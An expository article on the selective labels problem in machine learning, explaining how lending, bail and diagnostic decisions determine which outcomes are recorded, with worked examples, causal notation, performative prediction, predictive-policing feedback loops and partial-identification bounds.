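# Selective labels: when decisions determine which outcomes are observed

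## Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that people train a model to predict and use to test its predictions. Labels are selective when an earlier decision about each case determined whether its outcome was recorded. The problem is common in lending, criminal justice and medicine, where institutions base decisions on forecasts that they can check only if they decide one way.

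A bank deciding whether to lend cares whether the applicant will repay, but it observes repayment only for the applicants it accepts. According to *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), one German bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. Nobody knows how many of the other 5,780 applicants would have defaulted.

In the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the outcome at issue as a missed court date or a new crime before trial. Courts observe this outcome only for the defendants they release.

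Doctors usually use a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) to decide whether to send a man for a biopsy, which would show whether he has prostate cancer. They recommend the biopsy only if his PSA is above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml. Researchers therefore have little information on how many men below the threshold have cancer. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives this gap as a typical example.

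### Notation

Five quantities describe a case, whether the case is an applicant, a defendant or a patient.

- X, the recorded features: everything about the case that is in the data and that a model can use, such as income, age or earlier charges.
- Z, the unrecorded information: what the decision maker knew about the case but the data do not contain, such as how an applicant answered a question in the interview.
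- D, the decision: 1 if it reveals the outcome (lend, release, test) and 0 if it does not.
- Y(1), the potential outcome: what would happen to the case under D = 1, whether or not anyone takes that decision. Here 1 stands for the event that the forecast is about (default, a missed court date or new crime, a positive biopsy) and 0 for its absence.
- Y, the recorded label: equal to Y(1) when D = 1, and missing when D = 0.

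A decision policy is the rule, human or automated, for making a decision from what is known about a case. A loan officer's policy can use both X and Z, but a model's can use only X. The observation probability, e(x) = P(D = 1 | X = x), is the probability that a case with recorded features x receives the decision that reveals its outcome. The German bank's average observation probability across all its applicants was about 41%.

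Writing Y(1) assumes that the outcome may depend on the decision in that case, but not on who or what made the decision, nor on the decisions in other cases. D'Amour (2025) states this assumption in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Under this assumption, a borrower who would repay a loan approved by a human officer would also repay the same loan if a program approved it.

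Notation differs between papers. D'Amour codes a granted loan as 0 and a refused loan as 1, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses Z for the decision.

Here are five invented loan applicants. The values of Y(1) in brackets are ones that no lender could ever see.

| Applicant | X: monthly income, late payments last year | Z: what the loan officer noticed | D | Y(1) | Y |
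|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €3,200, none | nothing unusual | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | €1,900, two | had a signed contract for a better job | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | €1,900, two | could not explain what the loan was for | 0 | (1) | |
| 4 | €2,600, one | nothing unusual | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | €2,400, three | nothing unusual | 0 | (0) | |

The lender's file contains the X, D and Y columns. It records one default in three loans, but if the lender had approved all five applicants, two would have defaulted. The lender will never learn that applicant 5, whom it rejected, would have repaid.

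Missing outcomes differ somewhat between fields. If a bank refuses a loan, there is no repayment or default, so Y(1) is purely hypothetical. If a man doesn't get a biopsy, he still either has cancer or doesn't, and a test could find out which. Both cases look the same in the data because the outcome is missing.

### The two tasks that the blanks damage

The first is training a model. An algorithm that learns from the labelled rows estimates P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x, D = 1), the default rate among applicants with features x *whom the officer approved*. A lender who wants to use the model on all applicants needs P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x). In the table, these two quantities differ for applicants with €1,900 and two late payments. Only one of the two such applicants has a label, so their observation probability is one half. That applicant repaid, so the estimated default rate is 0, but the true rate over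 both applicants is one half. The error can't be detected from the file, because the officer's reason for treating the two differently is in the Z column. Even ten thousand rows from this officer would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a severe case of this among heart patients. To confirm an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden fall in the blood supply to the heart, doctors need an invasive catheter examination, which they order for only some patients. The researchers further trained three existing electrocardiogram models on catheterised patients to predict who would go on to receive a stent or a bypass. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing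 scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, which means that the untested patients they ranked as safer tended to be in more danger.

The two sets of scores measure different outcomes. Untested patients have no coronary diagnosis, so the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days, which they call an imperfect proxy. That switch may explain some of the fall but probably not all of it, since models trained only on forms of the disease visible in an electrocardiogram still scored 0.680 to 0.709.

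Their explanation of the reversal depends on Z. Suppose one form of the disease leaves no trace in the electrocardiogram but causes symptoms, and doctors act on those symptoms. In the team's simulation, when testing is most targeted, a patient with the least alarming electrocardiogram has a 0.815 probability of being tested if he has the hidden disease and 0.135 if he does not (both calculated from the simulation's settings). By Bayes' rule, being tested multiplies his odds of hidden disease by 0.815/0.135, or about six. A patient with the most alarming electrocardiogram has a 0.9 probability of being tested either way, so being tested does not change his odds. Among tested patients, less alarming electrocardiograms are therefore associated with more hidden disease. A model that fits those patients perfectly will learn this association and apply it to untested patients, for whom it is false.

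The second task is judging whether a model would decide better than the people whose decisions produced the data. In lending, researchers can run a model on old applications, so both its decision and the loan officer's are known for every past case. If the officer lent and the model would have refused, the repayment record shows who was right. If both refused, the choice between them makes no difference. But if the officer refused and the model would have accepted, no one knows whether the applicant would have repaid, and these are the cases that matter most to a lender hoping to expand credit. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending.

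Suppose a model would lend to applicants 1, 2, 3 and 5 in the table and refuse applicant 4. Refusing applicant 4 would be right, because that loan defaulted. The file has no outcomes for applicants 3 and 5, so the lender can't tell whether the model's four loans would have led to no defaults, one or two. The officer's three loans led to one default. Depending on the missing outcomes, the model is either clearly better than the officer or clearly worse.

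Analysts often deal with this by measuring performance only among approved applicants. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) warns that the result may not hold for all applicants, because lenders do not approve loans at random. In the table, this method would give the model a perfect record, since both of its labelled loans were repaid. D'Amour adds that a bad loan costs the lender money and appears in the file, while refusing someone who would have repaid mostly hurts the applicant, and the mistake goes unrecorded.

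### Earlier names for the problem

Several fields had worked on these gaps for decades before computer scientists gave them their present name. In statistics the general theory starts with Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, who asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made some of the data go missing. For Bayesian and likelihood methods his answer had two parts: the data must be "missing at random", and the parameter that governs the missingness must be distinct from the one under study. Applied to decisions, missing at random means roughly that among cases with the same recorded features, the decision has no further connection with the outcome:

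P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x, D = 1) = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x, D = 0).

Applicants 2 and 3 break this condition. The "roughly" is necessary because authors have used the term "missing at random" inconsistently, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*

Economists came to the problem through wages. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that became a famous *Econometrica* article in 1979, considered the wages of women, which a survey can record only for women who have a job. Let a woman's potential wage be βX + U, where U collects everything about her earning power that the data lack. Let her take a job only if γW + V is above zero, where W holds the recorded facts that bear on working, such as small children at home, and V the unrecorded ones. The average wage among working women with given X and W is then

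βX + E(U | V > −γW).

A regression on working women alone leaves out the second term. Heckman recognized that the missing outcomes could therefore be treated as a familiar problem, a missing explanatory variable. If U and V follow a joint normal distribution, the missing term is a constant times a known function of the probability that the woman works. An analyst can first estimate that probability, then compute the function and add it to the regression.

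He also described a symptom of this bias, in which a variable that affects only whether a woman works, such as having children, can appear to affect her wage. The bias is not always large. In a sample of 1,735 married women, he found evidence of it in the equation for hours worked but little in the one for hourly wages.

In credit scoring, methods for handling this problem are called reject inference. Kozodoi (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, defines them as techniques that assign labels to rejected applicants to offset the bias of learning only from accepted ones. Some of this work borrowed directly from economics, and *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) cites several studies that used Heckman's two-stage model.

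Medical researchers have called this problem work-up bias, following Ransohoff and Feinstein in 1978, and verification bias, following Begg and Greenes, who proposed a correction for it in 1983. It can distort the measured accuracy of a diagnostic test when mostly patients with a positive result go on to the definitive examination. Researchers often failed to notice it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites two reviews. The first covered 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had a verification bias the investigators had not recognised. The second found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

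### What the 2017 papers added

The name "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). The same five researchers also published a study of bail that year, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). Both papers examined whether a model would decide better than the people whose decisions had generated its data, and both seriously considered that those people might have known things missing from the data.

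Heckman's model already included unrecorded information, in the terms U and V, and his bias arises when the two are correlated. But his correction depends on an assumption about the shape of their joint distribution, and he was not comparing one decision maker with another. In the 2017 setting, the unrecorded information Z makes released defendants unrepresentative of detained defendants with the same file, and it also gives the judge knowledge that the model would lack. If judges detain people for good reasons that are not in the file, a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the danger posed by those detained, and it will appear to make better decisions than the judges.

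Whether judges use Z well is an empirical question, and Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that a key problem is that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. They also raised a complication unrelated to missing outcomes. A judge may care about racial inequities, or care more about violent crime than other crime, and so may look like a poor forecaster of overall crime while pursuing a different aim.

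Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which compares models with judges without estimating the missing outcomes. It relies on some decision makers being more lenient than others. The researchers tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard adjustments for sample selection often fail even when the records are complete and Z is empty. This can happen when every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, because the observation probability for those cases is zero and there are no labels to adjust. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* therefore requires two conditions for exact answers about a model's performance. Outcomes must be missing at random given the recorded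 features, and the observation probability must stay above some positive minimum. When judges see more than the file, the paper derives a range of possible values for particular measures of loss.

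## Influence on a label's value and influence on its existence

When loan officers, judges or doctors use a model, its output affects the data collected next. A high risk score may lead a lender to refuse an applicant, so that no repayment record ever exists. This is influence on the label's existence. A high score may instead lead the lender to approve the loan at a higher interest rate, and the higher payments may push the borrower into default. This is influence on the label's value, because the score changes the outcome itself while the decision to lend is held fixed.

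Let M be the model's output for a case, D(m) the decision the case would receive if the output were m, and Y(1, m) the outcome that would follow if the decision were 1 and the output were m. Writing Y(1) instead assumes that the output affects the outcome only through the decision. The model influences whether a label exists if D(m) ≠ D(m′) for some case and some pair of outputs. It influences a label's value if Y(1, m) ≠ Y(1, m′) for some case and some pair of outputs.

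In a causal graph, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second. The two influences are separate paths out of M:

```
model output M → decision D → outcome recorded or not
model output M → potential outcome Y(1)
```

The recorded features X and the unrecorded information Z also have arrows into both D and Y(1). These influences cause the problems that exist even without a model, as when a loan officer approves only the applicant who has a better job coming.

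A model influences a label's value if changing the model's output, with the decision D held fixed, would change the outcome. D is only the act that reveals the outcome, so everything else can still respond to the output, including the interest rate, the conditions of release and the treatment. A model influences a label's existence if changing the model's output, with everything about the person held fixed, would change whether the outcome is recorded. Both tests also apply to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, if people act on its answers.

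Nobody can run either test on a single case, because a case receives only one output. Researchers can run the existence test on groups by showing judges the score for a random half of defendants and comparing release rates. The output may have no influence. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool's recommendations about which employment programme would suit each jobseeker.

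Testing whether the score influences a label's value is harder, even with randomization. If the score changes whom judges release, the released defendants in the two halves are different kinds of people, and their outcomes would differ even if the score had no effect on anyone's behaviour. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) addresses this problem by assigning AI recommendations to cases at random and keeping the assignment single-blinded, so that the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the human decision. If that decision is a plain yes or no, this design rules out influence on the label's value.

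### Four combinations

A model can have either influence, both or neither.

| | Does not influence existence | Influences existence |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not influence values** | A rain forecast | A confidential credit score used for yes or no at a fixed interest rate |
| **Influences values** | A published forecast of a bank run | A credit score that also sets the interest rate |

A rain forecast does not affect whether it rains or whether a gauge collects the rain. Liu and colleagues use a related parable about a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The person only needs a good prediction, because carrying the umbrella has no effect on whether it rains.

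By contrast, if a newspaper predicts that a bank will run out of cash, some readers will withdraw their money, which may make the prediction come true. Everyone can still see whether a run happened, so the label is never missing.

Now suppose a lender charges every borrower 6%, uses a score only to approve or refuse, and tells nobody the score. It makes no difference to an approved borrower whether the score was 0.05 or 0.15, so the value test shows no influence. The existence test shows an influence wherever a change in the score would turn an approval into a refusal.

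If the lender also sets the interest rate by the score, the score influences the label by both tests. Suppose applicant 2 from the invented table, who earns €1,900 a month, borrows €10,000 over three years. She pays about €304 a month at 6% and about €342 at 14%, and the extra €38 may make her miss a payment. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives this as an example of a prediction that causes outcomes, because the bank's assessment of a client determines the rate, which then changes the client's finances. The lender will see more defaults among borrowers with high scores and may take this as proof that the scores were right.

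Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, using control theory, the study of systems whose outputs feed back into them. In what they call an ML model feedback loop, a case's features and label enter the training data only if the decision is positive. In an outcome feedback loop, the decision changes the label before anyone observes it, as when a higher interest rate affects whether a borrower repays. They note that both loops can operate in the same lending business.

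### Performative prediction

In machine learning, the study of influence on a label's value is called performative prediction. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the phenomenon as a shift in the data distribution in response to a model's deployment.

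According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would always turn out wrong because people would act on them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can come true even when people act on it. For example, let ŷ be the published forecast of the share of deposits that savers will withdraw this week, and let R(ŷ) be the share they withdraw after reading it. Both lie between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line R(ŷ) = ŷ at some point, and a forecast of that value comes true when published.

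More than one forecast may be accurate. Savers might withdraw 2% of deposits after a forecast of 2%, and 80% after a forecast of 80%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the second would ruin the bank. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved much more generally that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data. He also showed that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

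Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into supervised learning. Ordinarily, a developer looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of features and outcomes. In their framework each θ produces its own distribution, 𝒟(θ), and the developer has to care about the performative risk, the average loss of θ on the data that θ itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(X, Y; θ)], with (X, Y) drawn from 𝒟(θ).

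Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the influence of predictions on outcomes with a biased coin. The feature X is 1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability of Y = 1 is ½ + μX + εθX. The number ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = 1. A developer who ignores the influence sets θ = 0.2 and predicts 70%, but the prediction raises the true rate to 74%. If the developer retrains the model to predict 74%, the true rate becomes 74.8%. With repeated retraining, the prediction approaches 75%, where it equals the true rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable.

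This stable model does not have the lowest performative risk. Its average squared error is 0.1875, while a model that predicts 83.3% has an error of 0.1833, even though the true rate is then only 76.7%. The exaggerated prediction makes the outcomes more one-sided, so they are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore say that a model can predict well either by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means moving the world to where prediction is easier.

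Performative prediction covers influence on values, but it also covers changes in the features, for example when applicants improve their credit records to get a better score. Most of the theory assumes that the developer sees every outcome in 𝒟(θ), so it leaves out influence on existence. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) combined the two problems in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* and found that retraining on accepted applicants can fail badly even when the model has no influence on values.

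### Decisions with more than two options

A bail hearing has more possible results than release and detention. Liu and colleagues list release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, and a money bail amount. Suppose an analyst codes every release as D = 1 and a high score leads the judge to add electronic monitoring. D is still 1, but the monitoring may make the defendant more likely to come to court or to get caught breaking a rule. By the value test, the score has influenced the label's value.

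The analyst could instead split D = 1 into plain release and monitored release, and give each defendant a potential outcome for each. The influence on values then disappears, because the score only affects which of these potential outcomes occurs. But the analyst observes at most one of them for each defendant, and so has two incomplete sets of labels instead of one. A lender can do the same with interest rates, with the same drawback. Whether a model influences values therefore depends partly on how finely the analyst defines the decision.

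For a time, Cook County, Illinois, used a table that recommended supervised release for defendants whose risk scores were above a threshold. There, supervision meant electronic monitoring, while a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. Liu and colleagues describe the evidence on such programmes as mixed. If supervision does lower the rate of missed court dates, a model trained on all released defendants in a county that supervises high-scoring defendants will underestimate their risk in a county that releases them unsupervised, because their labels, though observed and correct, record what happened under supervision.

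A similar problem arises in medical triage, where the predicted outcome determines whether a score can influence a label's value or only its existence. For example, a score might help doctors decide which patients to examine for a blocked coronary artery. If the outcome is whether the artery is blocked today, the score can influence only whether the label exists, since nothing the doctors do afterwards changes whether the artery was blocked. If the outcome is a heart attack within 30 days, the score can also influence the label's value, because a patient whose examination leads to a stent may avoid the heart attack.

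*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors often predict a condition in order to prevent it. If treatment works, an accurate model can look inaccurate. Suppose a warning system identifies 100 hospital patients who each have a 30% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and treatment reduces the risk to 10%. If all are treated, about 10 deteriorate, and the hospital concludes that the system exaggerated the danger threefold. If the developers retrain the system on these records, it will give such patients a risk of 10%. If doctors then stop treating them, about 30 in every 100 will deteriorate. Every patient has a label, so the error comes entirely from the treatment's influence on the labels' values.

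### Missing outcomes recorded as zeros

A defendant in jail can't miss a court date through carelessness or commit a burglary across town. A clerk might therefore record "no offence" for every detained defendant. As history this is accurate. As a value for Y(1), which is what the defendant would have done if released, it may be false. The recorded label now equals D × Y(1), and the rate that a model will learn from it is

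e(x) × P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x, D = 1),

the observation probability times the offence rate among those released.

Recording zeros for detained defendants can reverse which of two groups looks more dangerous. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, the files within each group are identical, and the judge picks whom to release at random within each group. In group A, 40 would offend if released, and the judge releases 20. In group B, 20 would offend if released, and the judge releases 80. About 8 released defendants in group A will offend, and about 16 in group B. If the clerk leaves the labels of detained defendants blank, the recorded offence rates are 8/20 = 40% and 16/80 = 20%, which are correct. If the clerk writes zeros, the rates are 8% and 16%, so group A looks half as dangerous as group B when it is actually twice as dangerous.

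Once the missing labels are filled in with zeros, nobody reading the file would suspect that any were missing. The score's influence on whether a label exists has become an influence on the label's value. If a score leads the judge to detain someone who would have offended, that person's label is now 0 instead of missing, when release would have made it 1. A developer who retrains on this file will also find almost all the defendants with the highest scores recorded as harmless.

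Police patrol data has the same problem, usually without anyone choosing to code it this way. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to recommend where to send officers. The paper distinguishes reported incidents, which residents phone in, from discovered incidents, which officers find. An area without officers produces no discovered incidents, and software that works from counts treats this absence of records as an absence of crime.

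Ensign and colleagues model this process with an urn of coloured balls. There are two areas, A and B, and one officer. Each day the officer draws a ball, goes to the area that matches its colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn. The proportions of colours in the urn represent the software's estimate of where crime happens. The model deliberately makes favourable assumptions. An officer who visits an area discovers crime at exactly its true rate, and patrols do not affect that rate. Any error in the model therefore comes from which crimes are recorded.

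Suppose the chance of finding a crime on a visit is 10% in area A and 11% in area B. Officers should then visit the two areas almost equally often, but Ensign and colleagues proved that in the urn model all the patrols go to area B in the long run. If half of the balls are B's, B receives 0.11/(0.11 + 0.10), or 52.4%, of new balls. Once its share of the urn reaches 52.4%, it receives about 55% of new balls. B's share of new balls is always larger than its share of the urn, so its lead keeps growing. When the two rates are equal, the split of patrols depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start, so it never shows that the areas are the same.

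They also ran simulations with figures from Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls in the urn, and the area with the second most started with 379. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the first area, but the model assigned all of them there. Adding reported incidents, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

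Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to patrols. If officers go to area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, the police would drop 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, the two areas then contribute equally, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the right proportions. When the researchers applied the same filter to the data going into PredPol, a commercial system, its recommendations also moved around the correct share, though with a lot of noise. The fix relies on officers and residents recording crime at its true rates, and the researchers acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime.

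Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues mention. A lack of recorded crime could then mean that no officers were there to see it, or that thieves saw the police and stayed away. Even with a single patrol, the record measures crime with an officer present, while the city may want to know how much there would be without one. A high forecast can also change how much crime happens while officers are present, if it sends more cars to an area that would have had one anyway or sends them back every day for a month. By the value test, such a forecast influences values. Pagan and colleagues describe a model of inspections in which incidents fall as inspections increase and rise at sites without any. The urn model leaves out these effects, so its result is evidence only about influence on existence.

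### Selective labels and intervention effects

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a taxonomy that separates these problems. Its causal graph links recorded features, unrecorded information, decisions and outcomes, and distinguishes the outcome people care about, such as reoffending, from the proxy in the data, such as re-arrest. The first question in the taxonomy is whether the decision can affect the outcome. When a person and a model estimate the nutritional content of a meal, their estimate can't change that content, so the only problem in the taxonomy that remains is measurement error, a gap between the outcome and its proxy.

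If the decision affects the outcome, selective labels become possible, along with three other difficulties. Intervention effects occur when past decisions changed the probability of the outcome, as a medical treatment does. Selection bias occurs when recorded or unrecorded facts about a case influenced the decision, and confounding occurs when some unrecorded facts influenced both the decision and the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues think that selective labels are most troublesome in combination with selection bias. A model that informs decisions usually influences a label's value through intervention effects.

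They also point out that the potential outcome an institution wants to know depends on what it offers. A bank offers an opportunity and wants to know what will happen if the applicant gets it, Y(1). A child welfare agency offers an intervention and wants to know what will happen without it, Y(0). For example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child welfare risk model, was meant to estimate the risk of maltreatment before the county does anything. Y(0) is unobserved for exactly the children the agency helps.

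In child welfare, both influences can arise from one decision. When someone reports a concern about a child, agency staff decide whether to investigate. A child can be placed in foster care only after an investigation, so a screening score that informs this decision influences whether a placement label exists. Recording "not placed" for a child whom nobody investigated would repeat the clerk's mistake with detained defendants. If the investigators also see the score, it may affect whether they recommend placement, and so influence the label's value too.

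Other outcomes, such as a child's admission to hospital, can occur with or without an investigation. Every child may then have a label, but for investigated children the label describes what happened after the agency became involved. If the agency's help works, the children who were in most danger may have fairly ordinary records. Guerdan and colleagues cite Coston and others, who showed that models trained on such records systematically underestimate the risk for high-risk people who would respond best to the intervention.

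### Does refusing a loan change the outcome?

Guerdan and colleagues trace both intervention effects and selective labels to the same arrow, from the decision to the outcome. This suggests an objection to distinguishing influence on a label's value from influence on its existence. An applicant who is refused a loan doesn't buy the van she wanted, may never open her business, and may borrow from a worse lender. If the score that led to the refusal had all these effects, it seems odd to say that it influenced only whether a label exists.

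The model predicts only Y(1), whether an applicant would default if given this loan. When the lender refused applicant 5 in the invented table, Y(0) occurred instead of Y(1), but it remains true that he would have repaid. A higher interest rate is different because it changes what an approved borrower will do.

The difference affects how missing outcomes can be filled in. If the score is confidential and the interest rate is fixed, each applicant has one true value of Y(1), and a lender can observe more of these values by approving some applicants it would normally refuse. If the score also sets the rate, approving more applicants shows only how they behave at the rates they were given. To learn how they would behave at other rates, the lender also has to vary the rates.

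The reply holds only if the two assumptions behind the notation Y(1) hold. One is that decisions about other cases don't affect a case's outcome. Suppose that two bakers in a small town each apply for a loan to open a shop. If the lender approves both, they will split the customers and one of them will default. If it approves only one, that baker will repay. A high score that leads the lender to refuse the second baker can therefore change the first baker's outcome from default to repayment, even though the first baker's own score and decision are unchanged. Refusing one applicant then influences the value of another's label, which statisticians call interference.

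Refusals can also change people's behavior when the rule is known. If a bank announces that it will refuse anyone with more than one late payment, some customers will start to pay on time, and their new habits may make them better borrowers. Others may open several credit lines to improve their records, which, as Pagan and colleagues note, does not improve their ability to repay. Some will stop applying. Pagan and colleagues describe the same risk in college admissions, where a group with low admission rates may become discouraged from applying. When someone doesn't apply, the lender's data lacks their features as well as their label.

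Even if the bank does not announce a refusal, the applicant knows about it. If she takes an expensive loan elsewhere and returns to the bank a year later with more debt, the refusal may well have changed whether she would repay a new loan from the bank, although it did not change whether she would have repaid the one she was refused.

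## What can be learned from the observed labels alone

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and accepts 600 of them, and 60 of the accepted applicants default. The lender wants to know what the default rate would be if it accepted everyone. That rate combines the accepted and the refused applicants, each weighted by their share of the applications:

P(Y(1) = 1) = P(D = 1) × P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0).

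The lender's records give the share of applicants accepted (0.6), the share refused (0.4) and the default rate among those accepted (0.1). They don't show what share of refused applicants would have defaulted. If that share is q, the overall default rate is 0.06 + 0.4q, which is 6% if no refused applicant would have defaulted and 46% if all of them would have. The records fit every value in this range equally well.

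The range is 40 points wide because the lender refused 40% of applicants, so more records with the same refusal rate don't narrow it. Chance could easily move the observed 10% default rate by about 2.4 points in either direction with 600 loans, and by less than 0.1 of a point with 600,000. But a lender that received a million applications and refused 400,000 would still know only that the overall rate was between 6% and 46%. Refusing fewer people narrows the range. If the lender had accepted 950 of the 1,000 applicants and 57 had defaulted, the range would be 5.7% to 10.7%, which might be narrow enough for its purposes.

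Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data limit it to a range but don't determine its exact value. The ends of the range, 6% and 46%, are worst-case bounds. To get a narrower range from the same records, the lender has to assume something about the people it refused. Much of the theory of partial identification comes from Charles Manski, who began publishing on selectively observed outcomes in 1989.

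### Missing at random and overlap

The decomposition also holds among applicants with the same recorded features x. Let a(x) be the default rate among those the lender accepted and r(x) the rate at which the refused ones would have defaulted. A model trained on the labelled rows estimates a(x), and its error as an estimate for all applicants with those features is

a(x) − P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) = (1 − e(x)) × (a(x) − r(x)).

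The error is the share of applicants refused times the difference in average outcomes between accepted and refused applicants. For the two invented applicants with €1,900 and two late payments, it is ½ × (0 − 1), so the estimate is too low by ½.

If a(x) = r(x), outcomes are missing at random, and the error is zero no matter how many applicants the lender refused. Suppose the only recorded difference among the 1,000 applicants is whether they have made late payments.

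| | Applicants | Accepted | Defaults | Default rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 500 | 450 | 27 | 6% |
| Late payments | 500 | 150 | 33 | 22% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60 | 10% |

If outcomes are missing at random, 6% of the 500 applicants in the top row and 22% of the 500 in the row below would default, for a total of 140 defaults, or 14%. The model is then right about each kind of applicant, but the 10% default rate among accepted applicants is too low for the whole group because the lender accepted mostly people with no late payments. With many features, analysts usually correct for this by reweighting the labelled cases to match the mix of all applicants.

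Missing at random is guaranteed to hold if a computer draws a random number for each applicant and approves the loan when the number falls below a threshold that depends only on recorded features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives this as a sufficient mechanism and calls the condition restrictive outside such cases. Missing at random can also hold for human decisions, as long as whatever else influenced the officer, such as a bad mood, was unrelated to repayment. It fails when officers use "soft information" that predicts the outcome, such as Applicant 2's signed contract. This information can come from interviews, documents or a history that nobody logged.

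Even if a program made every loan offer, the repayment data may still be skewed by which applicants accept. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that a bank observes repayment only if it makes an offer and the applicant accepts the terms. Applicants know things about their own finances that the bank doesn't. If those with the best prospects tend to find a cheaper loan elsewhere, the people who take the bank's loan will be riskier than other applicants with the same files.

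Overlap, the other condition, requires e(x) to be above zero for every kind of applicant. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with an income below €1,500 a month. The decision depends only on recorded income, so no hidden knowledge is involved, but the bank has no labels below €1,500. A model trained on its loans will still predict a default rate for an income of €1,200 by extending the pattern it found at higher incomes. If many of the poorest applicants are students whose parents guarantee the loan, that prediction could be far too high. Overlap is also of little practical use if the bank accepts only one such applicant in 10,000, so statisticians often require e(x) to stay above some fixed minimum.

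Human discretion tends to undermine the missing-at-random assumption, while strict rules undermine overlap. Both conditions hold when decisions vary within every kind of case for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

### Comparisons that hold whatever the missing labels are

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to give a useful default rate, but they can sometimes show which of two models is better. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies them to a question from US employment discrimination law, whether an employer could replace its selection procedure with a less discriminatory one that serves its purposes equally well. The paper evaluates an algorithm by its average loss in each of two groups and by the difference between the groups on some measure of fairness. One algorithm beats another if it is at least as good on all three counts and better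 on at least one. The algorithms that no other beats form the fairness-accuracy frontier.

If outcomes are missing at random and there is overlap, the paper identifies this frontier exactly for any loss function. It also provides a statistical test of whether a given algorithm is on the frontier. If decision makers treated the two groups differently, the analyst has to compare cases within each group and needs labelled cases of every kind from both.

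Without the assumption that labels are missing at random, the results cover only yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in how often each group receives a positive decision. The fairness measure doesn't use outcomes, so the missing labels affect only accuracy. Any outcome rate from 0 to 1 among the unlabelled cases of each kind fits the data. To test whether another algorithm can outperform an existing one, the researchers fill in every missing label with the existing algorithm's prediction, so that it counts as making no mistakes on unlabelled cases. An alternative that still outperforms it will do so whatever the true labels are.

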